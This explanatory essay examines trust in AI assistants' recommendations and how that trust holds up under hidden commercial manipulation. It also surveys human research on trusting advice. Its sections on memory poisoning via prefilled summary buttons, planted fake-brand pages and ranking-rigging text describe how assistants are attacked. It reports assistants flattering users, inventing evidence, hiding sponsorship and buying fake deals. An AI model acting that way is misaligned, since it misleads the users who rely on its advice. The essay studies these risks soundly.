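# Trust in AI recommendations and the effect of hidden manipulation on it

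## What trust in an AI recommendation is, and how recommendations can be manipulated

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, that answer questions and give advice. A recommendation is an answer that favours one option over others, whether the options are products, news sources, medical treatments or views. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of chatbots' shopping advice, cites a 2025 measurement in which product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations.

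A search engine gives users a list to choose from, while an AI assistant usually chooses for them and doesn't show most of what went into the choice. Sellers, advertisers and the companies that run assistants all have reasons to influence that choice, and some sellers already try. It is unclear how public trust would change if such influence became common. That depends largely on whether users notice hidden influence, how they react when told about it, whether distrust of one assistant spreads to others (spillover), and whether people who trust assistants less also use them less. It also depends on whether it helps to label answers or to provide records of where they came from and what shaped them (provenance).

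Suppose a runner asks an assistant which running shoe to buy, mentioning her budget and wide feet. The assistant names one shoe, gives reasons and links to a shop. She can read the reasons and perhaps a few sources, but the answer does not show her the list the assistant picked from, the instructions from the company that runs it, or what it has kept in memory since last month.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

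The runner trusts the assistant if she is willing to act on its advice without checking it because she believes it is competent and serves her interests. Both beliefs matter, since a salesman on commission may know a great deal about shoes and still not deserve her trust on which pair to buy. Trust in this sense is a state of mind, and researchers usually measure it by asking people.

Reliance is following advice, whether or not the person trusts it. A runner may buy a recommended shoe despite having little trust in the recommendation, because her race is on Sunday, or she may trust it completely and buy nothing. Surveys of trust and records of behaviour can therefore show different trends and both be accurate.

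*Straight to the Product* (2026) measures something close to reliance by tracking which pages shoppers opened after an assistant answered them. When an answer named a specific product, the shopper visited that product's page within a day 2.07% of the time, compared with 0.02% in a baseline from an earlier week. On 44% of the days when shoppers opened a product page at the store the answer had named, they opened a page showing a product from their own answer. That share fell to 1.5% when the researchers compared the pages with a matched answer that somebody else had received. People who go shopping after asking an assistant therefore seem to go to the product it named. But a page visit is weak evidence of trust, because a shopper who opens the page to read the reviews is checking the advice, which is the opposite of trust as defined here.

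An assistant's trustworthiness is how far it deserves to be trusted. This has to be judged by how good its advice is and whether the advice serves the user. Users' confidence is poor evidence of it. Which?, a British consumer group, asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, and concluded that such tools often make mistakes and sometimes give risky advice. In its survey, one in six said they always or often rely on AI for financial advice, and one in five said the same for medical matters.

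Trust in an assistant is calibrated when it rises and falls with how much the assistant deserves it, so more trust is not always better. If people learn that an assistant has been secretly selling its recommendations, a fall in their trust improves calibration, even if it looks bad in a survey. But if the news also lowers their trust in an honest competitor, that fall makes calibration worse.

Calibrating trust is hard in practice because the answers give users little information about how reliable they are. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions, three times each, to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person ("my pick") in 79% of its answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called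 a product the best in 73% of those answers. Yet for 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the system, it called a product the best in some of its three answers but not all, and the products often changed between answers. A user who asks only once gets a firm pick with no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

*Straight to the Product* found a larger rise in visits after ChatGPT answers (2.2 points) than after Gemini answers (1.0). The comparison cannot show whether this tone affected behaviour, because the two assistants also differ in their users and in many other ways.

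### Persuasion, steering and hidden manipulation

An assistant that talks the runner out of a racing shoe by explaining that it runs narrow is persuading her. The reason is true, it bears on what she wants, and she can weigh it. Steering, by contrast, is making a recommendation favour a party for a reason other than the user's interest. Steering can be open, as when a line above the answer states that a manufacturer paid for its place, which lets the runner discount what follows. That line is a disclosure, and the manufacturer is a sponsor, a party that pays to have its product or message shown or favoured.

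Hidden manipulation is steering that the user isn't told about and that would change how she weighs the advice if she knew. The second condition excludes trivial cases. For example, if two shops sell the same shoe at the same price and the assistant links to the one that has a partnership with the assistant's owner, she might not care. The condition also means that whether steering counts as manipulation depends partly on the user, because a runner who assumes that every link is an advertisement already gives the advice less weight.

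Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, offer a way to put a number on commercial influence. They define it as the difference that an intervention makes to the chance that the assistant recommends a given product:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, such as the question and the conversation so far. The intervention is π, and do(π) means that someone carries it out. The second term is the same probability with no intervention. Suppose the assistant would name a particular shoe in 10 of 100 answers to the runner's question without the manufacturer's intervention, and in 18 of 100 with it. The influence is then 8 percentage points.

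With figures like these, the runner cannot detect the intervention from the answer she received, because the assistant might have named the shoe anyway. By the usual rule for comparing two proportions, an auditor would need roughly 300 answers under each condition to tell 10% from 18% with reasonable confidence. The auditor would also need access to the assistant without the intervention, which outsiders seldom have.

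Qiu and Mei sort the interventions by who carries them out. An advertiser may pay the platform, the platform may favour its own products, or an outsider may manipulate the answer without the platform's cooperation. The effects can look alike, but payment calls for disclosure, self-preference for competition law, and outside manipulation for security work. Qiu and Mei also distinguish four depths of influence. The shallowest is a mention of a particular shoe. The second is framing, where an answer might dwell on cushioning and pass over price. The third is redirecting what the user does next, for instance towards one shop's checkout, and the deepest is shaping her preferences over months. They argue that companies and researchers have concentrated on mentions, which are the easiest to see and govern.

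The measure is useful but covers more than manipulation. A manufacturer that publishes honest fit measurements may raise the chance that an assistant recommends its shoe to people with wide feet. This counts as commercial influence under the formula, even though it is what the runner would want. The measure also uses the assistant's uninfluenced behaviour as its baseline, and that behaviour may not be neutral.

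### Hard cases

Suppose a company secretly pays to have an assistant favour its shoe, and the shoe is the best one for the runner who asks. If the assistant would have recommended it anyway, the payment did not steer the answer. If the assistant recommended it because of the payment, the answer was steered without her knowledge, which is hidden manipulation even though she got the right shoe. She cannot tell the two cases apart. Undisclosed payment therefore makes an assistant less trustworthy even when it does her no harm on that occasion, because her belief that the assistant serves her is true only by luck.

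An assistant with an unintended bias deserves less trust than its confident answers invite, but the bias is not manipulation unless someone is steering the user for a reason other than the user's interest. Manic (2026), in *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, had three Claude models pick from the same 20 products 1,980 times, and they never agreed on the top product. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch from a set of eight 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it only about 25% of the time. Such differences can arise without anyone paying for them. The bias becomes manipulation once a seller learns of it and exploits it, or once the company running the assistant finds out and keeps it because it is profitable.

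Flattery has a similar structure. A runner who asks why everyone loves a certain shoe has already suggested an answer to the assistant. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the marketing software company Ahrefs invented a brand and questioned assistants about it. Copilot coped with neutral questions but went along with leading ones. ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of 56 questions correctly but was still too polite when asked why people were praising the brand. Such an answer is untrustworthy because it pleases the user and may work against her interest. It becomes manipulation if the company behind the assistant knows about this tendency and keeps it because flattered users come back, since the answer then favours the company. Outsiders can rarely establish whether this is the case.

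A company may show a disclosure label that the runner never reads. If showing the label counts as telling her, any company could avoid blame by printing it in pale grey type. If she must also have read it, an honest advertiser would become a manipulator whenever a user was in a hurry. It seems best to treat blame and trust separately. Blame should depend on whether an ordinary user would have taken in the label. The effect on trust depends on whether this user did, because a label she never saw cannot have changed how she weighed the advice.

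### Order, instructions, training and memory

An assistant often works from a list, such as a page of search results or a shop's catalogue, and the order of that list affects what it picks. A marketplace, a search service, or a seller who pays for a better place can use this to influence the choice. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and randomised positions, prices, ratings and badges to isolate the effect of each. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

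In the same experiment, a "sponsored" tag lowered a product's chances of being chosen from a baseline of 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. An "overall pick" badge from the shop raised them to between 19.9% and 42.6%. A sponsor therefore does best by buying the position without the tag, and a marketplace that awards endorsement badges has more influence over the choice than one that sells advertisements.

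The effect of list position on a recommendation can be small. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had twelve models choose among five invented hotels and found that, on average, first place in the list was worth about $12 a night, roughly a tenth of the value of a full step in guest rating. In one model the advantage was about ten times larger. The models' stated reasons did not mention position, even where it had changed the choice, so a user could not learn of the effect by reading them. A better model design can remove most of the effect. *Ranked by Position* (2026) moved films with a relevance label of zero to different places in the input list. Their average rank in the output shifted by up to 3.09 places with an ordinary ranking model and by 0.06 with a model built to disregard order. In the ordinary model, the favourable places were regular enough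 that an attacker could search for them.

The company running the assistant can manipulate recommendations more directly, by writing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message and that the user does not normally see. This company may be the model's developer, or a shop that has built its own assistant on somebody else's model. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), for instance, the experimenters told a shopping assistant to push sponsored books and to hide this from the shoppers. According to Qiu and Mei's reading of the companies' own documents, as of May 2026 the companies whose major assistants carried advertisements said the advertisements were labelled, and none disclosed inserting paid content into the generated text itself.

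Instructions can also influence a recommendation through the questions an assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a platform that doesn't change the final ranking and only chooses what to ask the user about. Suppose a sponsor's shoe has excellent cushioning and a narrow fit, and a runner hasn't mentioned the width of her feet. The assistant asks how much cushioning she likes but doesn't ask about width. She answers truthfully, and an honest ranking based on what the assistant now knows puts the sponsor's shoe first. An auditor would find no paid boost in the ranking. The demonstration uses simulated shoppers, so it shows that the method can work, but not whether any company uses it.

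Some company decisions shape an assistant's answers without involving any specific product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Google both have agreements that give them real-time access to Reddit, and that OpenAI also has an agreement with the publisher Axel Springer. Runners on Reddit may give excellent advice, but the user has no way of knowing that a contract helped decide whose advice the assistant could read.

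Training sets a model's general dispositions, including which brands it tends to name first. The developer controls training, and an outsider might influence it by getting material into the training data. This route leaves users with less to inspect than any other, since there is no instruction, page or saved note to find. The effects researchers have measured look more accidental than deliberate. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues saw market share move substantially between products, and the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller could lose a good part of its sales through assistants overnight without anyone intending it. A developer could also produce the same pattern deliberately, and outside tests of the model's choices alone would not show whether it was intended.

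Outsiders can have a lasting influence on an assistant's recommendations by changing what it remembers. Many assistants keep notes between conversations about the user's preferences, projects and standing instructions. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft described companies trying to add their own entries to those notes, a practice the researchers named "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A website offers a button that promises to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for the summary, which also includes an instruction to treat the company as a trusted source from then on. If this works, a runner who clicks such a button on a shoe shop's blog in March may find the shop in her assistant's answers in May.

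Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct promotional attempts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Ready-made code for adding such buttons is freely available, which probably explains how the practice spread.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, or how many memories or recommendations changed as a result, and it said that effectiveness varied by assistant and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier in Copilot, its own assistant. Email is only one of the places where such links circulate, so 50 is probably an undercount. Manipulation through memory also leaves more evidence for a suspicious user to find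 than the other routes do. Hovering over the link shows the full address, including the request, and most assistants have a settings page where users can view and delete saved memories. But the runner would have to think of looking there weeks after pressing a button that did what it promised.

### Web pages written to sway assistants

AI assistants that search the web before answering can read anything published there. Marketers call writing for these assistants generative engine optimization (GEO), by analogy with search engine optimization. Much of it is harmless. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers and told it not to invent features. Market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, with no significant change in three quarters of the cases.

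Other methods rely less on describing the product. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) added popularity claims about units sold, and the models' accuracy at picking the right product fell by 18.5% to 24.5%. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), researchers appended text to the retrieved product content and got their chosen product ranked first about 80% of the time across four models. Those models date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been superseded.

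In the most extreme cases, the recommended product does not exist. On March 15, 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer rights programme exposed operators who seeded fake reviews online and got an invented brand into the top recommendations of Chinese AI assistants within hours. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) measures how easily this works. Its benchmark, FORGE, takes ten pages of real search results for each of 225 products and replaces the main brand on some of the pages with a made-up one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. A model then reads the ten pages and makes a recommendation.

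With the top three pages altered, the twelve models recommended the fake brand in 13% to 74% of cases. The average rate was highest for restaurants and other places to eat, at 82%, and lowest for phones and computers, at 23%. For bags and shoes, the category closest to the runner's case, it was 37%. Individual models ranged from 7% to 73% in that category, but each model's figure rests on only 15 products. One explanation that fits this pattern is that models are harder to fool when they already know the real brands. A single altered page fooled the two weakest models 27% of the time when it ranked first, but had little effect lower down the list.

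Some of Luo and Chen's other findings were unexpected. Models that reasoned at length before answering did worse than the same models with reasoning switched off, by 18 points in one case and 9 in another. Telling models to be wary of unfamiliar brands added 10.5 points to the average rate at which they were fooled. Fooled models also invented evidence, including community recommendations and drop tests that appeared nowhere in the altered pages. This matters for trust because such details make an answer sound well researched. Putting editorial sites ahead of forums in the list helped every model the researchers tried it on, but removed only about a sixth of the fakes.

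Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. In their benchmark, SearchGEO, the model runs its own searches and may search again before it answers. Text hidden in a page's code almost never worked. A single page posing as an institution succeeded 14% of the time on average. Several apparently independent sources that agreed with each other succeeded 25% of the time, or 37% if they also cited one another. Four models appear in both benchmarks, and they rank in nearly the opposite order.

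| Model | FORGE: fake brand recommended | SearchGEO: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 9.1% |

Part of the gap arises because the SearchGEO column averages in hidden-text attacks, which hardly ever succeed. Averaging can't explain all of it, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every type of attack in SearchGEO but was fooled by half the fakes in FORGE. The freedom to search again may help some models, and models may be more careful about health and money than about restaurants. In FORGE, a fake's success depended almost entirely on being first in the list, while in SearchGEO first place made no clear difference. This evidence doesn't justify telling the runner that one assistant is safe and another is not. The tests do indicate that planted pages can change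 recommendations in most of the models tested, by amounts that depend heavily on the set-up.

Both benchmarks also assume that the planted page already appears in the search results. Getting it there takes work, and neither benchmark estimates how often operators succeed. It may be feasible, because Luo and Chen found that in more than half of their searches the first result was a page where ordinary account holders can post, such as a forum or a blog platform.

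Newer models may be harder to manipulate. In a test that ConsumerAffairs reported in September 2026, the marketing agency Fractl placed an invented company among five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Claude Fable 5, the newest of the nine, was the only one that consistently said it could not verify the company and left it out.

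Users can see part of this route, because assistants often show links to their sources. Opening those links would not have helped much in FORGE, where the altered pages read like ordinary reviews. Comparing assistants is also of limited use, because honest answers to the same question can cite different pages, so a difference in sources is not a warning sign. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that, for the same shopping question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of the web domains they displayed, and shared none in 77% of comparisons.

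### How often assistants show shoppers risky shops

The benchmarks show what can happen under attack, while a few tests have examined which sites assistants recommend to shoppers in ordinary use. The largest recent one comes from Podqi, a company that sells protection against counterfeits and so has a commercial interest in the result. In September 2026, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock, and collected 6,795 answers. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

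An AI answer can mention a risky site without recommending it. Of the answers that contained a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to buy, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 9% of all answers contained a risky site, so roughly 5% of all answers recommended one. In one of these, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were genuine.

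Podqi's choice of questions raised that figure. The questions covered where to buy a brand, which other sellers carried it and whether it had regional websites. Risky addresses were most common in answers to the regional and shipping questions, at 16%. The runner, who asked which shoe to buy, would meet this problem only if she then asked where to get it. Risky addresses were about twice as common for small brands as for well-known ones. The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round of the test to 7% in the second, but two rounds within one month are too few to call that a trend. Podqi did not follow real shoppers, so the test doesn't show how many people click such links or lose money.

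Podqi counted shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses that a fraudster might later take over, but not all of this is manipulation. An impostor who builds a site so that assistants will find it is manipulating their answers, while an assistant that makes up a regional shop, as some did, or lists a dead address has made a mistake. The shopper cannot tell the difference, and the harm to her may be the same.

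Other checks found similar problems. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake copies of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm's online shops in ChatGPT's results. A ChatGPT spokesperson told TechSpot that the sites were no longer in its search index. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* covered 2,905 responses from four assistants to questions about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Netcraft, which sells protection against online fraud, put the share of AI-generated answers with malicious links at 1.7%. This is lower than Podqi's figure, as expected given Netcraft's focus on large companies and narrower definition of harm.

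In all these tests, a person makes the payment and can check the address before typing in a card number. Assistants that do the buying themselves remove that step. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, tested nine models on 6,156 shopping trips that included an obviously fake offer. The models bought it 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did.

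## How users come to trust chatbot advice

Users who cannot see what shaped a recommendation have to judge it by other things. They start with opinions about machines in general and perhaps about the company behind the chatbot. They can then consider the answer's wording, length, tone and links, and after a few weeks they also know how some earlier answers turned out. Researchers have studied most of these influences, though more often with quiz questions, forecasts and personal dilemmas than with shopping.

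### Beliefs before the first answer

People differ in how much they expect from an automated system they have never used. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work with a simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. Before each task, participants estimated how likely the assistant was to be right. Their estimates were 8.4 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation. Participants with higher AI literacy scores also expected more of the assistant.

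This is consistent with *Trust in AI*, a review of 329 papers in which Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) divide the influences on trust into those that come from the person, the situation and the technology. They argue that the first two work in much the same way for any technology. For example, someone who readily trusts a new banking app will probably trust a new assistant too.

A company's name presumably affects trust as well. Someone who has used ChatGPT every day for a year is unlikely to treat its shopping advice like a stranger's. Biswas and colleagues used a simulated assistant, so they could not measure the effect of a known brand, but they tested whether opinions formed on one task carry over to the next. Their assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and participants did the tasks in different orders. Each 10-point increase in a participant's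 belief in the assistant at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief about 3 points higher on the next. Once the researchers accounted for participants' beliefs, the assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust from one task to another as irrational. That seems too strict, because good grammar checking is at least weak evidence that a company builds its products carefully. But it is poor evidence that the same assistant gives good advice on shoes.

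### Measuring how far people follow advice

Suppose the runner guesses that a weekend trip to a race will cost her $800. An assistant says $1,000, and she settles on a budget of $950. The standard measure of how far the advice moved her is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In her case this is (950 − 800) / (1,000 − 800) = 150 / 200 = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way towards the assistant's figure. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

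Psychologists first used the measure for advice between people, who tend to give each other's advice too little weight. Someone who gets an estimate from one randomly chosen person should generally average it with her own, which gives a weight of 0.5. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reviews research in which people move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice. A better-informed adviser deserves a weight above 0.5, while an adviser whom a hotel chain pays to say $1,000 may deserve a weight close to 0. The runner's 0.75 therefore doesn't show whether she relied on the assistant too much.

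The measure also reflects reliance rather than trust, since she may have added $150 only as a precaution. It works only when people's answers are numbers. Someone choosing between two shoes can't settle on a point halfway between them, so in studies of choices researchers usually record which option people pick or whether they let the machine decide.

### Why people both avoid and prefer algorithms

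The best-known evidence that people distrust machines comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real former students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions and saw their own results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

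The model predicted the students' results better than the participants did, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.16 across the studies that used this task. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even in the groups that saw both sets of results, where 83% of participants had seen the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only the participants who had seen the model win, the effect held in three of four comparisons. The fourth showed a difference in the same direction that could have been due to chance, but a larger repeat of that study found the effect clearly.

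This seems to happen because people judge a model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among those who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own. The second difference could be due to chance, even though the participants had made larger mistakes than the model.

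The same reluctance may harm businesses. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors.

Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, that people relied more on advice when told it came from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were accurate, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses. The average weight of advice, meaning how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice as a fraction of the gap, was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. At those averages, someone who first guessed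 143 pounds would have moved to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human one.

The preference also appeared when people predicted which songs would do well in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and whether two strangers would find each other attractive (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers on average expected people to prefer the human advice.

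These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in that study who had seen no mistakes chose the algorithm more often than the human forecaster. Participants in the labelling experiments had seen no mistakes either.

People's preference for an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In the labelling experiments the alternative was advice from other people, while in most of the aversion studies it was the participant's own judgement, which people tend to overrate. Logg and colleagues tested this directly and found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants compared it with their own estimates. It also weakened among national security professionals who make forecasts for a living, and this made them less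 accurate.

Trust in a chatbot may also depend partly on who people expect to do the job. *As the status quo shifts we're becoming more forgiving*, a researcher's article in The Week, describes experiments in which people judged the same mistake by a human or an algorithm. Participants were harsher on the algorithm when the researchers presented the task as traditionally human work. When the task was described as one algorithms normally do, participants were more forgiving of the algorithm and harsher on the human. If this holds for assistants, users should lose less trust in them after a mistake as asking them becomes routine.

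Some results still don't fit. Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 study in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice after seeing it make errors, and other work in which people preferred friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes. Choosing a running shoe is partly a matter of fit, which a machine seems well suited to judge, and partly a matter of taste. The runner might be expected to prefer an assistant to strangers on a forum, and her own experience of shoes to both.

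### Conversations with language models

Unlike a statistical model, which gives a number, an assistant gives reasons and answers objections, usually politely. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared conversations of this kind with human advice. Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study involved 572 people, including those who gave advice, and everyone with an adviser knew whether it was supposed to be a person or a machine.

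People rated ChatGPT as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The gap in trustworthiness was 0.92 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of study. But donations hardly differed, averaging £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is only weak evidence that trust in an assistant doesn't affect what people do. ChatGPT endorsed what the participant was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. If an adviser tells people to do what they had already planned, their decisions will look the same however much they trust the adviser. When advisers suggested an amount, the average amounts were also nearly identical, at £36.70 for ChatGPT and £35.90 for humans. A better test would have the assistant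 argue for something the user did not already favour.

The human advisers were also anonymous paid strangers, so the comparison is weaker evidence about machines and people in general. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote 64.5. ChatGPT also gave reasons for its recommendations more often and shared more facts about the charity. This difference in effort may explain some of its lead in the ratings.

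In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to an assistant about relationships every day for five days. The assistant had access to earlier conversations for some participants, to answers from a long questionnaire for others, and to neither for the rest. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed. Familiarity may have changed participants' impressions even though they had little chance to check whether the assistant was competent, because advice on repairing a friendship rarely proves right or wrong within five days.

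People do not accept everything an assistant tells them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few participants followed moral advice that was poorly justified. They also cite a study in which people reported following an assistant's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. Self-reports are weaker evidence than records of behavior, but both findings suggest that the content of an answer matters.

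### Confidence, length and tone

Rewording an answer can change how much people believe it, even when its content stays the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. These models are long out of date, but the experiment is mainly about how people read the answers.

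In one part of the study, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded and how long its explanations were. Participants' confidence was lowest when the model said "I am not sure", higher when it said "I am somewhat sure", and highest when it said "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised confidence. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

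Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a person rates a correct answer higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. People who read long explanations scored 0.54, and those who saw only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence scored 0.57, a difference too small to be meaningful.

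The models' explanations left out some of the information the models had about whether their answers were correct. A model assigns a probability to the answer it gives, and these probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's probability, people judged better which answers to believe. Their final answers on the exam questions were no more accurate, probably because most of them didn't know the subject well enough to replace a bad answer with a better one.

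ChatGPT recommends products confidently, even though its picks can change from one answer to the next. This probably leaves a runner shopping for shoes too certain about the pair it names. Telling her that it is unsure and might have named another shoe would help her more, though it would probably sell fewer shoes.

A warm tone also makes a good impression, even on experts. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which covers two studies with 210 participants, experts compared AI answers to requests for everyday advice with the most popular Reddit answers. They ranked the AI answers higher for effectiveness and warmth, and were more willing to seek advice from the same source again. Human advice could compete with the AI's after subtle polishing. This suggests that part of the AI's advantage lay in presentation, although polishing may also have made the advice clearer.

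Links and citations probably make a chatbot seem more competent, but none of these experiments tested them separately. Unlike confident wording, links and citations can be followed by a reader, but this gives little protection against planted reviews.

### When the reasons matter more than the recommendation

People seem to care about an assistant's reasons at least as much as its conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. Three AI advisers commented on each dilemma. The first recommended the option the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third appealed to the participant's values but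 recommended the opposite option.

When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the one that matched only their values 40% of the time, the one that matched both their values and their decision about 32%, and the one that matched only their decision about 30%. Someone who would turn down a promotion for her family's sake apparently prefers an adviser that also talks about family, even if it tells her to take the promotion because the money will help her children.

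One sensible explanation for this preference is that an adviser who shares a user's concerns but disagrees with her conclusion may tell her something new. The preference weakened when participants imagined using the same advisers for new tasks, and the share who refused any adviser rose from 12% when the AI would only advise to 38% when it would act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical, so they measure stated willingness rather than reliance. Still, Park and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that people who like an assistant's advice on shoes will also give it their card number.

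### How right and wrong answers change trust

Experience ought to correct first impressions, and to some extent it does. Biswas and colleagues compared their participants with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a run of right and wrong answers, the ideal change in belief after each answer is:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

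Here the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ measures how firmly the person held her initial opinion, as a number of imaginary earlier answers. Suppose the runner thinks an assistant is right 70% of the time and holds this view as firmly as if she had seen nine answers. If the first answer she sees is wrong, her belief should change by (0 − 0.7) / (9 + 1) = −0.07, to 63%.

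Real participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far, which would leave her at roughly 66%. They let the assistant answer for them more often when they thought it was more accurate, and less often when they were more confident in their own ability. A user who starts with too high an opinion of an assistant can therefore keep relying on it for some time after the evidence shows it is less accurate than they thought.

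Confident mistakes are a partial exception to this slowness. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with a simulated AI. On each of 60 questions, players saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, then bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right. The game then showed them whether it was. The questions had invented premises, so players could not look up the answers and had only the stated confidence to guide them.

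For one group, the AI's confidence was a good guide throughout. For another, it was a good guide on ten questions, then the AI was confident and wrong on five, and then its confidence was a good guide again on 45 more. The first group bet about 7 cents on average, and the second about 5 cents. The second group also became worse at judging the AI, doing so correctly 78% of the time compared with 89% in the first group. Bets fell less when the AI was right but unsure on the five questions instead.

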